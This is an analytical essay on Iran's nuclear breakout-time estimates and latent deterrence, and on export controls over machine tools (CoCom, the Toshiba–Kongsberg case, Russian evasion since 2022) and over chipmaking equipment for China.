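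Such calculations tend to underestimate breakout time. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, warn that simple formulas assume an ideal arrangement of centrifuges, which Iran's plants did not have. They correct for this with computer simulations and data from Iran's centrifuges, which generally lengthens the estimate considerably. Iran Watch describes its figures as theoretical minimums.

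### A one-year target

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers, based its limits on breakout time. American negotiators wanted a breakout time of at least a year so that other governments would have time to respond to a violation.

In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015), Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, explains that breakout time has to cover both detection and action. He thought inspectors would notice an open violation within about two weeks, but if Iran tried to conceal it, collecting and analysing environmental samples could take three months or more. On the terms then reported in the press, he estimated a breakout time of only seven to eight months, and feared that governments might have three or four months left to act.

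His figures also show roughly how many centrifuges correspond to a breakout time of one year. Enriching natural uranium for one weapon takes about 5,000 SWU, and Iran's first-generation centrifuges could each do up to 1 SWU a year, so about 5,000 of them would need a year. The final deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 of these machines for ten years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. Iran could keep about a thousand more installed.

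That arithmetic works only if Iran has to start from something close to natural uranium. The deal therefore also limited Iran for fifteen years to a stock of 300 kg of uranium gas, enriched to no more than 3.67%. Albright and Burkhard estimate that one weapon would require about four times that amount. Iran had held many tonnes and had to give up most of its stock.

Research was the other weak point, because Heinonen warned that centrifuges then under development might be ten to twenty times as productive as the first generation, in which case a few hundred could replace several thousand. The deal restricted work on advanced models and, after the tenth year, their deployment, to prevent a sudden jump in Iran's total capacity. It also blocked the plutonium route for at least fifteen years.

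The official breakout time of twelve months depended on a debatable assumption about which machines Iran would reinstall in a crisis. Albright and Burkhard calculated 12.4 months if Iran brought back only its first-generation centrifuges, but seven to eight if it also used about 1,000 advanced ones that the deal had put into storage. They considered the second case more likely. American energy officials had privately acknowledged the assumption to one of the two researchers, but supporters of the deal continued to cite twelve months. Even the lower figure was a large improvement on the two or three months that analysts estimated before the negotiations.

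President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and in 2021 it stopped the additional monitoring that the deal required. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) describes the first part of the decline in breakout time. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives the later American estimates.

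| Date | Estimated breakout time | Who made or reported the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | 2–3 months | Arms Control Association |
| January 2016, when the 2015 deal took effect | About 12 months | US government |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | US State Department official |
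| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | US Defense Intelligence Agency |

The methods behind these estimates differ, but the differences are small compared with a fall from a year to a week. Returning to the deal could have taken machines and uranium out of use, but it would not have fully reversed that fall. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that even if Iran resumed all its obligations, breakout would take less than a year because its engineers had learned to run better centrifuges.

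### What breakout time leaves out

A government with enough enriched uranium for a weapon still has to convert it from gas to metal, build the explosive device and, if it wants a missile warhead, make the device small and sturdy enough to fit. American officials estimated in 2022 that this would take Iran about a year. General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer at the time, put it at several months in 2023, and a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put it at about two years.

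Shorter breakout times look less alarming once the other steps in building a weapon are included. When negotiators concluded the 2015 deal, American intelligence expected Iran to need about a year to produce the uranium and a year for the other steps. It assumed Iran could do both at once, so the total was about a year. By 2022 the estimate for the uranium had dropped to a week, but the estimate for the other steps was still about a year, so the official estimate of the time to a finished weapon had hardly changed.

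The Arms Control Association argues that people who confuse the two measures exaggerate the urgency and may be too quick to support a military strike. It also doubts that any government would risk sanctions or war for one untested bomb, and making several would take longer. Albright and Burkhard, however, regard uranium production as the last stage that outsiders can reliably stop, because a country can do the remaining work in small, secret workshops that may escape detection until the country tests a device. Breakout time is a poor forecast of when a bomb will exist, but it can still be a reasonable deadline for intervention.

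The one-year estimate also assumed that Iran would use the plants it had declared. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Heinonen calls this route a "sneak-out" and notes that outsiders had missed or been slow to discover Iraqi, Libyan, Syrian and North Korean facilities. Albright and Burkhard estimated in 2020 that a hidden plant with 3,000 advanced centrifuges, supplied with low-enriched uranium from elsewhere, could produce material for a weapon in about three months. Inspectors watching every declared centrifuge would see nothing unusual unless they noticed the missing uranium.

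The estimate also does not depend on what a government intends. Iran's breakout time shortened sharply in 2019 and 2020, but the Arms Control Association saw no sign of a decision to build a bomb. Iran announced its violations in advance, allowed the IAEA to report them and offered to reverse them in return for sanctions relief. In 2025, when breakout time was under a week, American intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a weapon.

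### Iran without inspections

Breakout estimates also depend on data from inspectors, who count the centrifuges and measure the stocks. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, and inspections of the bombed sites stopped. The IAEA has not been able to check what happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that, under its own guidelines, the agency should verify such material every month.

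A fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, adds to the uncertainty. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began before the inspection could take place. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency told its members in a confidential report of November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held any nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets of the bombing.

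The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) records that some members of Congress questioned the operation because President Trump had already described Iran's main enrichment facilities as "completely and totally obliterated". That June, Iran reaffirmed in a memorandum with the United States that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. American and Iranian officials have said that Iran has not resumed enrichment, and Iran's foreign minister has said that the uranium is under rubble and that Iran has no plan to recover it. Inspectors have not been able to confirm these statements.

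In November 2026 Iran refused to discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pointed out that the IAEA had lost track of its stock of highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. In the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, which was undamaged and uses Russian fuel.

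Both parts of the breakout calculation are uncertain because nobody outside Iran can confirm how much enriched uranium it could recover or how many centrifuges still work. Iran Watch concluded after the first strikes that Iran might need less than a month to enrich uranium for a small arsenal once a secret site was running, or several years if it could salvage little or nothing. The number of weapons the stock could supply also depends on the analyst's assumptions. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, estimated up to ten. Iran Watch estimated twelve from a slightly smaller stock because it assumed that each weapon would need less uranium.

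The bombing probably lengthened Iran's breakout time because it destroyed so much equipment, but it also ended the inspections needed to measure the change.

### Whether latency deters or provokes

Governments might want a short breakout time in the hope of deterring attackers. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced a dataset for studying this and other effects of latency. It covers 253 enrichment and reprocessing plants built between 1939 and 2012 and records details such as whether a plant had a military purpose, foreign help or a period of secrecy. Thirty-one countries acquired the capacity to build a bomb in those years but only ten built one, so latency has been a poor predictor of nuclear armament.

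The two political scientists also found preliminary evidence that other countries were less likely to start military disputes with latent states. This is a correlation, and countries with enrichment plants tend to have other advantages, such as industrial strength or powerful allies, that could discourage an attack. Mehta and Whitlark compared latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017) and reached a more pessimistic view. In Brewer's summary, they argue that latency brings more risks than benefits, and that the risks include pressure or force from countries that want to stop a weapon from being built.

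Scholars have since tried to specify when latency helps. Fuhrmann distinguishes three threats a latent state can make: to build a bomb if provoked, to build one and then use it against the attacker, or to leave the attacker unsure whether a bomb already exists. In April 2025, two months before the strikes on Iran began, he wrote in War on the Rocks that North Korea may have benefited from such doubt in 1994, because the CIA thought there was an even chance that it already had one or two weapons. He added that Iran could conceivably then use the same strategy.

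In Fuhrmann's theory, latent deterrence works best when a state can make fissile material, has a great deal at stake and can reassure others that it is not determined to build a bomb. Tristan Volpe, whose work Brewer also reviews, places the "sweet spot" for bargaining between having little capacity and being on the verge of a bomb. A state needs enough capacity to make its threat to build a bomb believable, but a state on the verge of one cannot easily persuade its enemies that it will hold back if they give way.

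Brewer uses Iran's experience from October 2023 to January 2025 to test these ideas. At first Iran's latency seemed to help it. The United States twice avoided formally censuring Iran at the IAEA, in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because officials feared that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme. In April 2024 Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's response, its officials openly threatened to reconsider their policy against nuclear weapons, probably in part to prevent an Israeli strike. Israel nevertheless weakened Iran's allies, missile production and air defences over the following months. Iran then made fewer public threats, while its scientists quietly did more research relevant to a weapon. American and Israeli intelligence agencies noticed this research, and it became one of Israel's main reasons for attacking in June 2025.

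Brewer attributes Israel's decision to spare the main nuclear sites in October 2024 mostly to American pressure rather than to Iranian deterrence. The attack that followed under a more permissive American president supports this explanation. He concludes that Iran's nuclear capacity was advanced enough to alarm its enemies but so vulnerable that they were tempted to attack it. His account of what Iranian leaders believed is less certain because it relies on public statements, press reports and interviews with foreign officials.

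How strongly this counts against Fuhrmann's theory depends on whether Iran met its reassurance condition. Brewer thinks it did, with a caveat, because neither American nor Israeli intelligence believed that Iran's supreme leader had ordered a bomb. But with breakout times so short, the absence of an order may have done little to reassure Israel. If the condition requires an enemy to feel reassured, Iran plainly failed it, and so would most hostile states with a stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

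In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) still expects latent deterrence to work best for Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which can make fissile material but which few people suspect of running weapons programmes. All three accept IAEA safeguards (RSIS, 2026). They also have American protection, so it would be hard to tell whether their latency or their alliance had deterred an attacker.

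## Export controls on machine tools

Machine tools that can shape centrifuge parts are on the nuclear dual-use list, but governments restricted their sale long before that list existed. During the Cold War, Western countries and Japan tried to keep the best ones from the Soviet Union, mainly because its arms factories would use them.

A country that buys machines for making missile parts, rather than a finished missile, can keep producing those parts for years. A Pentagon advisory panel therefore recommended focusing export controls on manufacturing know-how and "keystone" production equipment, as Wrubel (1989) recounts in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*.

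Modern machine tools also replace skilled workers, because a program guides the cutting through computer numerical control (CNC). IStories' *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* (2024) explains that Soviet arms factories relied on lathe operators and millers who needed 10 to 15 years to become experts. Most had retired or left by the time Russia began rebuilding the industry. A CNC operator needs about a year of training, so an imported machine supplies some of the tacit knowledge that Khan's customers could not get from drawings.

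Officials control exports of machine tools by setting thresholds for features they can measure. One is the number of axes, the independent directions in which a machine can move or turn the tool or the workpiece. A machine that can move five axes at once can cut a curved turbine blade without the errors introduced by re-clamping the metal. In the early 1980s the Western allies banned sales of machines with three or more independent axes to the Soviet bloc, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

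Another common measure is positioning accuracy, or how close the tool gets to the programmed point. Japan tightened its rules in August 2026. According to a Taiwanese commentary, 愛傳媒's *日本嚴控五軸機床軟硬體出口 衝擊大陸航空、半導體、軍工等精密製造* (2026), the new threshold for five-axis machines is an accuracy of about 0.003 mm.

### CoCom and foreign availability

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in January 1950 and had sixteen members by 1987. Its purpose, according to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1987), was to protect the West's lead in weapons quality. Members agreed on three lists, covering nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods. A member government needed the unanimous consent of the others to sell one of the more sensitive items to a communist country.

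CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its lists were secret, it could not punish members, and it relied on each government to report its own proposed exports. Wrubel describes a permanent staff of about a dozen and an annual budget of roughly $500,000. The United States usually wanted longer lists than its allies did, and it had less trade to lose. Trade with the communist bloc accounted for 1.7% of American exports, but 2% to 6% of the total trade of the larger European countries.

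Exporters often argued that the Soviet Union could buy the same machine elsewhere. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined several such cases in *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983). In 1972 an American company wanted to sell the Soviet Union equipment for making precision bearings. A committee of government departments unanimously recommended refusal because the equipment would probably ease a shortage in Soviet military production. The Commerce Department then sent a technician to a Swiss bearing manufacturer, where he watched American and Swiss grinding machines working side by side and judged them comparable. The Defense Department dropped its objection without considering whether anyone could persuade the Swiss to stop selling.

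That same year, officials approved the export of numerically controlled milling machines to a Soviet truck plant, partly because Sweden, West Germany and Italy could supply similar ones. CoCom was supposed to restrain sales by West Germany and Italy too, since both were members. The foreign availability argument could therefore become circular, with each supplier citing the others.

CoCom's controls could also penalise a company that followed the rules. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then reversed its decision because France was selling the Soviets similar presses, and asked CoCom for an exception. France had never sought CoCom's approval for its own sales and would not admit to them, so the committee rejected the American request and Cyril Bath lost the sale.

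### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet Union was looking for machines to make quieter submarine propellers. A spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy had revealed that the United States could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Milling machines that move along many axes at once can give large propellers the smooth, complicated curves that reduce this noise.

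Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, turned down a Soviet request in the mid-1970s. A French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently filled that order instead, according to a later Toshiba inquiry reported by Time. When Soviet officials raised the subject again, Toshiba Machine's president told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business".

In 1981 the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport ordered four MBP-110 milling machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and had nine axes. Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company, made the introductions, and C. Itoh, a much larger one, handled the export. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, agreed to supply the numerical controllers (the computers that guide the cutting) and the propeller software.

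To get a licence, Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a different model, the two-axis TDP 70/110. It said a civilian electricity utility in Leningrad would use the machines. No MITI inspector questioned the application. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controllers were for simpler equipment. When Soviet visitors came to the Japanese factory, engineers demonstrated only the simple functions during working hours and showed them the rest after everyone else had left.

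The companies shipped the machines in downgraded form, and Kongsberg employees restored their full capability in Leningrad, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*. Two of the machines were working by December 1983. Toshiba Machine then sold four smaller, five-axis machines for $10.7 million without Kongsberg's help, this time calling them drilling machines.

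Accounts differ on how the sales came to light. In one, a Wako Koeki employee tried to blackmail the companies and then reported them. In another, American defence officials noticed quieter submarines and inferred the sales from other clues. Japan was slow to act. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's retrospective, records that Tokyo denied the allegations in 1986 and rejected them again that December based on information from Toshiba. Toshiba Machine employees had meanwhile burned records in the factory's furnaces. Norway began a serious investigation early in 1987. Japan sent in the police only after the American press reported the case, and it admitted the violations that summer.

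Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. It also banned C. Itoh from selling machine tools to those countries for three months. The police arrested employees, and senior executives at both Toshiba companies resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Members of the U.S. Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Reagan administration opposed sanctions because it considered weak national controls the main problem, but Congress included them in a trade law it passed in August 1988.

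Japan also raised the maximum prison term for such violations from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to about 80. Norway, which had six licensing officials, proposed more staff and random checks. These reforms addressed a weakness, since the fraud had worked largely because licensing authorities believed what the exporters wrote.

### Did the machines make submarines quieter?

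American officials described the damage as enormous. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare in response. King's College London cites alleged costs ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion and says the true cost is difficult to determine.

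The Soviet Union may have been able to make quiet propellers before Toshiba's machines arrived. Toshiba employees who visited the Leningrad factory reported seeing a French machine cutting a "very twisted propeller" suitable for a quiet submarine. They had a motive to blame a competitor, but their account fits the French order of the 1970s. Wrubel, who largely accepts the Pentagon's view of the damage, notes that the Soviet Union had made advances of its own. American officials later thought that the five-axis machines had made the submarine propellers and that the nine-axis machines, the most notorious part of the sale, had made propellers for aircraft carriers.

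Some of those who described the damage had something to gain. According to the CIA officer, many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for sharply higher submarine spending, while others in Washington used it in trade disputes with Japan. The machines probably helped the Soviet Union make good propellers, but they came into use only from late 1983, which left little time to transform a fleet by 1987. No public evidence separates their effect from that of French equipment or Soviet engineering.

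### Machine tools for Russia since 2022

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, keeps a common list of controlled goods but gives no member a veto over another's sales. Russian arms factories later bought many Western machines. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence has identified 1,400 Western machines at 160 Russian weapons plants. About 80% probably arrived before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

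Japan restricted new sales in stages. Its first ban, in March 2022, covered only machine tools already on international control lists, according to Seisanzai Japan's *Tighter export control regulations based on the situation in Ukraine* (2022). The Moscow Times (2024) reported almost two years later that Japan had added CNC machine tools as a category. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), Japan extended its catch-all rule in October 2025, so exporters now need a licence if they see a significant risk that an unlisted machine tool will help make conventional weapons.

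Intermediaries in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and China supplied many of the machines that Russia could no longer buy directly. A Spanish dealer told IStories that it had sold a used Swiss machine to a Turkish buyer, who arranged the transport. The dealer showed papers confirming delivery to Turkey, but Russian customs records listed the machine as entering Russia. C4ADS (2024), an American research group, found that Russian subsidiaries of foreign manufacturers were still obtaining their parent companies' products after the parents had supposedly left the country. EU bans do not fully cover European manufacturers' subsidiaries in countries such as Turkey, China and India, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia acquires European and Chinese machine tools worth $ 18 billion*.

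Manufacturers can lose track of machines even when they sell them legally. Russian imports of machines and parts made by the Japanese company Tsugami rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024, mostly through China, according to customs records in The Insider's *Yen don't stink*. Japan's economy ministry then found that more than 300 Tsugami machines had gone missing after being sold to seven Chinese companies. Investigators had traced about 30 to Russia by August 2025, as Prots reported in *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*.

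Estimates of the total trade vary widely because they count different things. IStories found CNC machines and components worth 6.4 billion roubles (roughly $75 million) in the 2023 customs data, and an analyst it interviewed thought the true figure was much higher. The Economic Security Council of Ukraine counted more than 22,000 machines between January 2023 and July 2024. Litnarovych's *Russia Acquires a Whopping $18.2 Billion in CNC Machines Despite Sanctions* puts the total, with components and consumables, at $18.2 billion. UNITED24 Media reported that machine tools alone accounted for just over $4 billion of that.

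China supplied about 20% of Russia's imported machine tools before the invasion, 62% by the end of 2022 and 71% in 2024, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russian Machine Tool Industry* (2025). The Economic Security Council puts the share in 2023 and 2024 at 80% to 90%. Either figure suggests that foreign availability has greatly weakened the controls.

China has not replaced everything, however. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can’t Solve* reports that at a Moscow trade fair in 2026, a Chinese company under EU sanctions displayed a machine with a control system made by Fanuc of Japan. According to the Ukrainian news site ZN.UA, Fanuc and its German competitor Siemens legally sell controllers to Chinese manufacturers, who build them into their own machines, some of which go on to Russia. Controllers look more like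 a chokepoint than finished machines do, but controller makers are reluctant to give up a market as large as China.

The restrictions have still made it harder for Russia to buy what it needs. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) covers 50 types of goods most important to the war, including CNC tools. The value of Russia's reported imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period, even though its arms industry was expanding. The data omit some smuggling and some countries, so the real fall was probably smaller.

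Threats against intermediaries seem to have helped. In July 2024 a senior US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks about financing sensitive trade with Russia. Indian exports to Russia in one group of goods, mainly electronics, fell from $137 million in August to $7 million in September.

### Machines that lock themselves

Some manufacturers have tried to keep control of a machine after selling it. Mazak, a Japanese company, announced that it would put relocation detectors in all its new machines, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*. If someone moves the machine, it will not restart until the owner gets a new code from Mazak. DMG MORI, a German-Japanese manufacturer, uses GPS, and an authorised employee has to register a machine's installation site before it can run.

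A relocation lock lets the manufacturer question the user of a machine that has been moved before issuing a code to unlock it. This works only if the device survives tampering and the person issuing the code checks the answers. Russian technicians have offered to disable GPS units for a fee. Tsugami could not remotely shut down its machines that had reached Russia, so Japan ordered it to stop supporting them. DMG MORI said in 2023 that it was still developing a system to track and disable machines remotely, according to Agentstvo's *Russian military-industrial complex continued receiving German machine tools*.

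The controls burden legitimate owners. The Taiwanese commentary on Japan's new rules repeats a Chinese commentator's story of a factory that moved a Japanese machine within its own premises, found it locked and had to pay a high fee to restart it. This is only an anecdote, but a customer who expects such trouble has a reason to buy a Chinese machine.

Relocation locks also have no effect on machines that stay where the manufacturer installed them, and many machines in Russian weapons plants have been in place since before 2022. These machines still need parts and repairs. Yurchenko (2026), in *Investigation*, used leaked documents to show that Galika-Service, a Russian company with Swiss links, had maintained Western machines at arms factories throughout the full-scale war. More than fifty Russian defence companies were using such machines.

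## Export controls on chipmaking equipment

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, so they are a much better chokepoint than machine tools. The Soviet Union could buy propeller-milling machines from France as well as Japan, and Russia now buys machine tools from China.

### From lithography machine to AI system

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips working together. Firms such as Nvidia design the chips, and most pay TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. TSMC starts with a blank disc of silicon, called a wafer. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and other machines then etch material away, deposit new layers and measure the result. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times. Finer patterns fit more transistors on a chip and let it do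 more calculations with the same amount of electricity.

ASML dominates lithography, although Nikon and Canon of Japan still make older types of machine. Tokyo Electron and three Californian companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, lead in most other steps. New competitors struggle to enter the market because a faulty tool can ruin many expensive wafers, so chipmakers hesitate to try unproven equipment. The established suppliers also keep improving their machines by working inside the most advanced factories.

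ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing its best machines, which have around 100,000 parts. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and the lasers. American national laboratories did much of the early research in the 1990s with money from Intel, and an ASML subsidiary in California makes the light source. These American contributions later gave the US government a legal basis for claiming jurisdiction over machines built in the Netherlands.

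Machines are also easier to control than the chips they produce. According to The Next Web, a $200 million lithography tool needs years of servicing by its manufacturer, whereas intermediaries can reroute a chip.

### Extreme and deep ultraviolet

The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older ones use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength and prints coarser patterns. The narrowest line that a machine can print in a dense pattern with a single exposure is roughly

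*line width = k × wavelength / NA*

Here NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and *k* depends on the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm), so their limit is about 36 nm. Standard EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and have an NA of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nm.

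Chipmakers can get around the DUV limit by multi-patterning, printing some of the lines first and then others in the gaps. TSMC made its first "7-nanometre" chips this way in 2018, without EUV. (Such names refer to a generation of chips and no longer match any measurement on them.) But every extra exposure takes time, costs money and adds a chance that the patterns will not line up. Misalignment lowers the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Halving the yield from 40% to 20% doubles the cost of each working chip.

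A ban on EUV machines therefore makes advanced chips more expensive without making them impossible, and governments have gradually turned their attention to DUV.

Governments also have to decide what to do about machines already in China. Under a ban on new sales, those machines can keep running for as long as someone can repair them and supply parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of a proposed American law, describes maintenance as constant work. ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts.

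### The foreign direct product rule

American export law normally applies to goods that leave the United States, but two rules extend it to foreign-made goods. Under the first, a foreign product bound for China usually needs an American licence if controlled American parts account for more than 25% of its value. The second, the foreign direct product rule, can apply to an item with no American parts if the item, or the major equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of American technology or software.

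In 2020 the US Commerce Department used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. TSMC made Huawei's chips in Taiwan but used American equipment, so the rule applied to it, and it stopped supplying Huawei that September. TSMC could not easily have defied the rule, because it needed its American suppliers to serve all its other customers.

The reach of these rules depends on where officials set the thresholds. The Commerce Department has since cut the content threshold for some chipmaking equipment from 25% to zero. A rule can also cover any machine that contains a chip made with American tools, which includes almost any modern machine because nearly every chip factory uses such tools.

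The United States claims jurisdiction over chipmaking equipment made in allied countries, then exempts countries that adopt similar controls of their own. It has mostly used this power over its allies as a threat. CoCom had no comparable power over its members.

### The controls from 2019 to 2026

The first important restriction came when the Netherlands did not renew an export licence. In 2018 China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, ordered an EUV machine, and the Dutch government licensed ASML to export it. American officials wanted to stop the sale but could not block it directly. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Commerce Department had found that the machine's American content did not exceed 25%. Senior officials lobbied the Dutch government instead. The licence expired in June 2019, before ASML had shipped the machine, and the Dutch never replaced it. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb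 ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ASML has still not sent an EUV machine to China.

On 7 October 2022 the United States went much further, restricting the supply of American equipment to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. The new rules set the threshold for logic chips, which do calculations, at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation, and set separate thresholds for two kinds of memory. They also barred American citizens, residents and companies from supporting such factories without a licence, an approach previously applied to weapons programmes. American suppliers withdrew staff from Chinese plants within days.

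Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell to China much of the equipment that American companies no longer could. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines in September. In October the United States claimed authority over exports of two older ASML models to advanced Chinese factories, and a year later the Dutch took over licensing of those models.

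The allied rules remained looser. ASML needs a licence to ship its more advanced immersion machines to certain Chinese companies but can still supply other parts of the Chinese market (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). The Netherlands also allows servicing and repairs in China.

In December 2024 the Biden administration added 24 types of equipment and three kinds of software to the American controls, restricted exports of the fast memory used in AI chips, and put 140 more organisations on a trade blacklist. It also wrote a new foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment, which exempted the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore.

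The second Trump administration made few changes to this system. In September 2025 it closed a loophole by extending the blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but it suspended the change for a year that November as part of a trade truce with China. It also began requiring the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix to get annual approval to send American tools to their Chinese factories, replacing their earlier open-ended permission. ChinaTalk wrote in June 2026 that the government had made no substantive update to its equipment controls since December 2024. The government had meanwhile loosened its rules on finished AI chips.

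### What China bought and built

Chinese companies stocked up between announcements. SEMI, the industry's trade association, puts spending on chipmaking equipment in China at $28.3 billion in 2022, $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in the first half of 2024. Some of the increase came from older orders that ASML was only then filling, and many of the machines were for ordinary chips that no rule covered.

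A U.S. House committee calculated that China spent $38 billion on imported equipment in 2024, or 39% of the main suppliers' revenue, according to NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* (2026). The suppliers' dependence on China has since eased. The Next Web reports that China accounted for 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and that the company expected about 20% in 2026 even without new restrictions.

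SMIC used its DUV machines to make chips that the October 2022 rules were meant to stop it from making. In September 2023 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in a new Huawei phone. In December 2025 it found a more advanced SMIC processor, which it placed in the 5-nanometre class, although the chip was less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre chips.

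SMIC does not publish its yields. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%, which it considered normal for the industry. If those figures are right, the cost per working chip had roughly halved in a year. Huawei's output was still small compared with that of Nvidia, which sells millions of AI chips a year. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year.

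Even these numbers may overstate China's manufacturing ability. TechInsights found dies made by TSMC inside some of Huawei's AI chips, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that TSMC had made more than two million such dies for buyers acting as fronts for Huawei. Some of the chips that Huawei assembled in 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what SMIC can make.

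China has made uneven progress on its own chipmaking equipment. ChinaTalk judges its etching and deposition tools to be at or near the standard needed for advanced chips, though perhaps slower and not yet available in sufficient numbers. Its lithography is far behind. Van Gerven mentions a South Korean press report that the Chinese company SMEE was mass-producing an immersion machine capable of making 10-nanometre chips, but the report gave no specifications.

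Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year, with help from former ASML engineers. The machine filled most of a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about eighteen years to go from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips. China might be quicker because its engineers know that the design works and some of them helped build it at ASML. They would still have to match Zeiss's mirrors and then make the machine run reliably all day, which depends heavily on tacit knowledge.

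### Delay and substitution

Supporters argue that the controls delayed China's chipmaking by years. In December 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind. The gap in release dates is smaller. TSMC's 7-nanometre chips came out in 2018, and SMIC's reached a mass-market phone in 2023. TSMC's 5-nanometre-class chips followed in 2020 and SMIC's in late 2025. SMIC was therefore about five years behind in both generations, compared with about four years at 14 nanometres, before the controls took effect.

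A steady lag is weak evidence for either side. SMIC might have caught up if it had received its EUV machine in 2019, or it might have struggled to use it, as Intel and Samsung did with new processes despite having access to every tool. The dates also don't reflect differences in cost and volume. A company can put a chip in a phone while losing money on most of the wafer, but it cannot easily equip large data centres that way. The low output of AI chips is therefore better evidence that the controls worked than the dates are.

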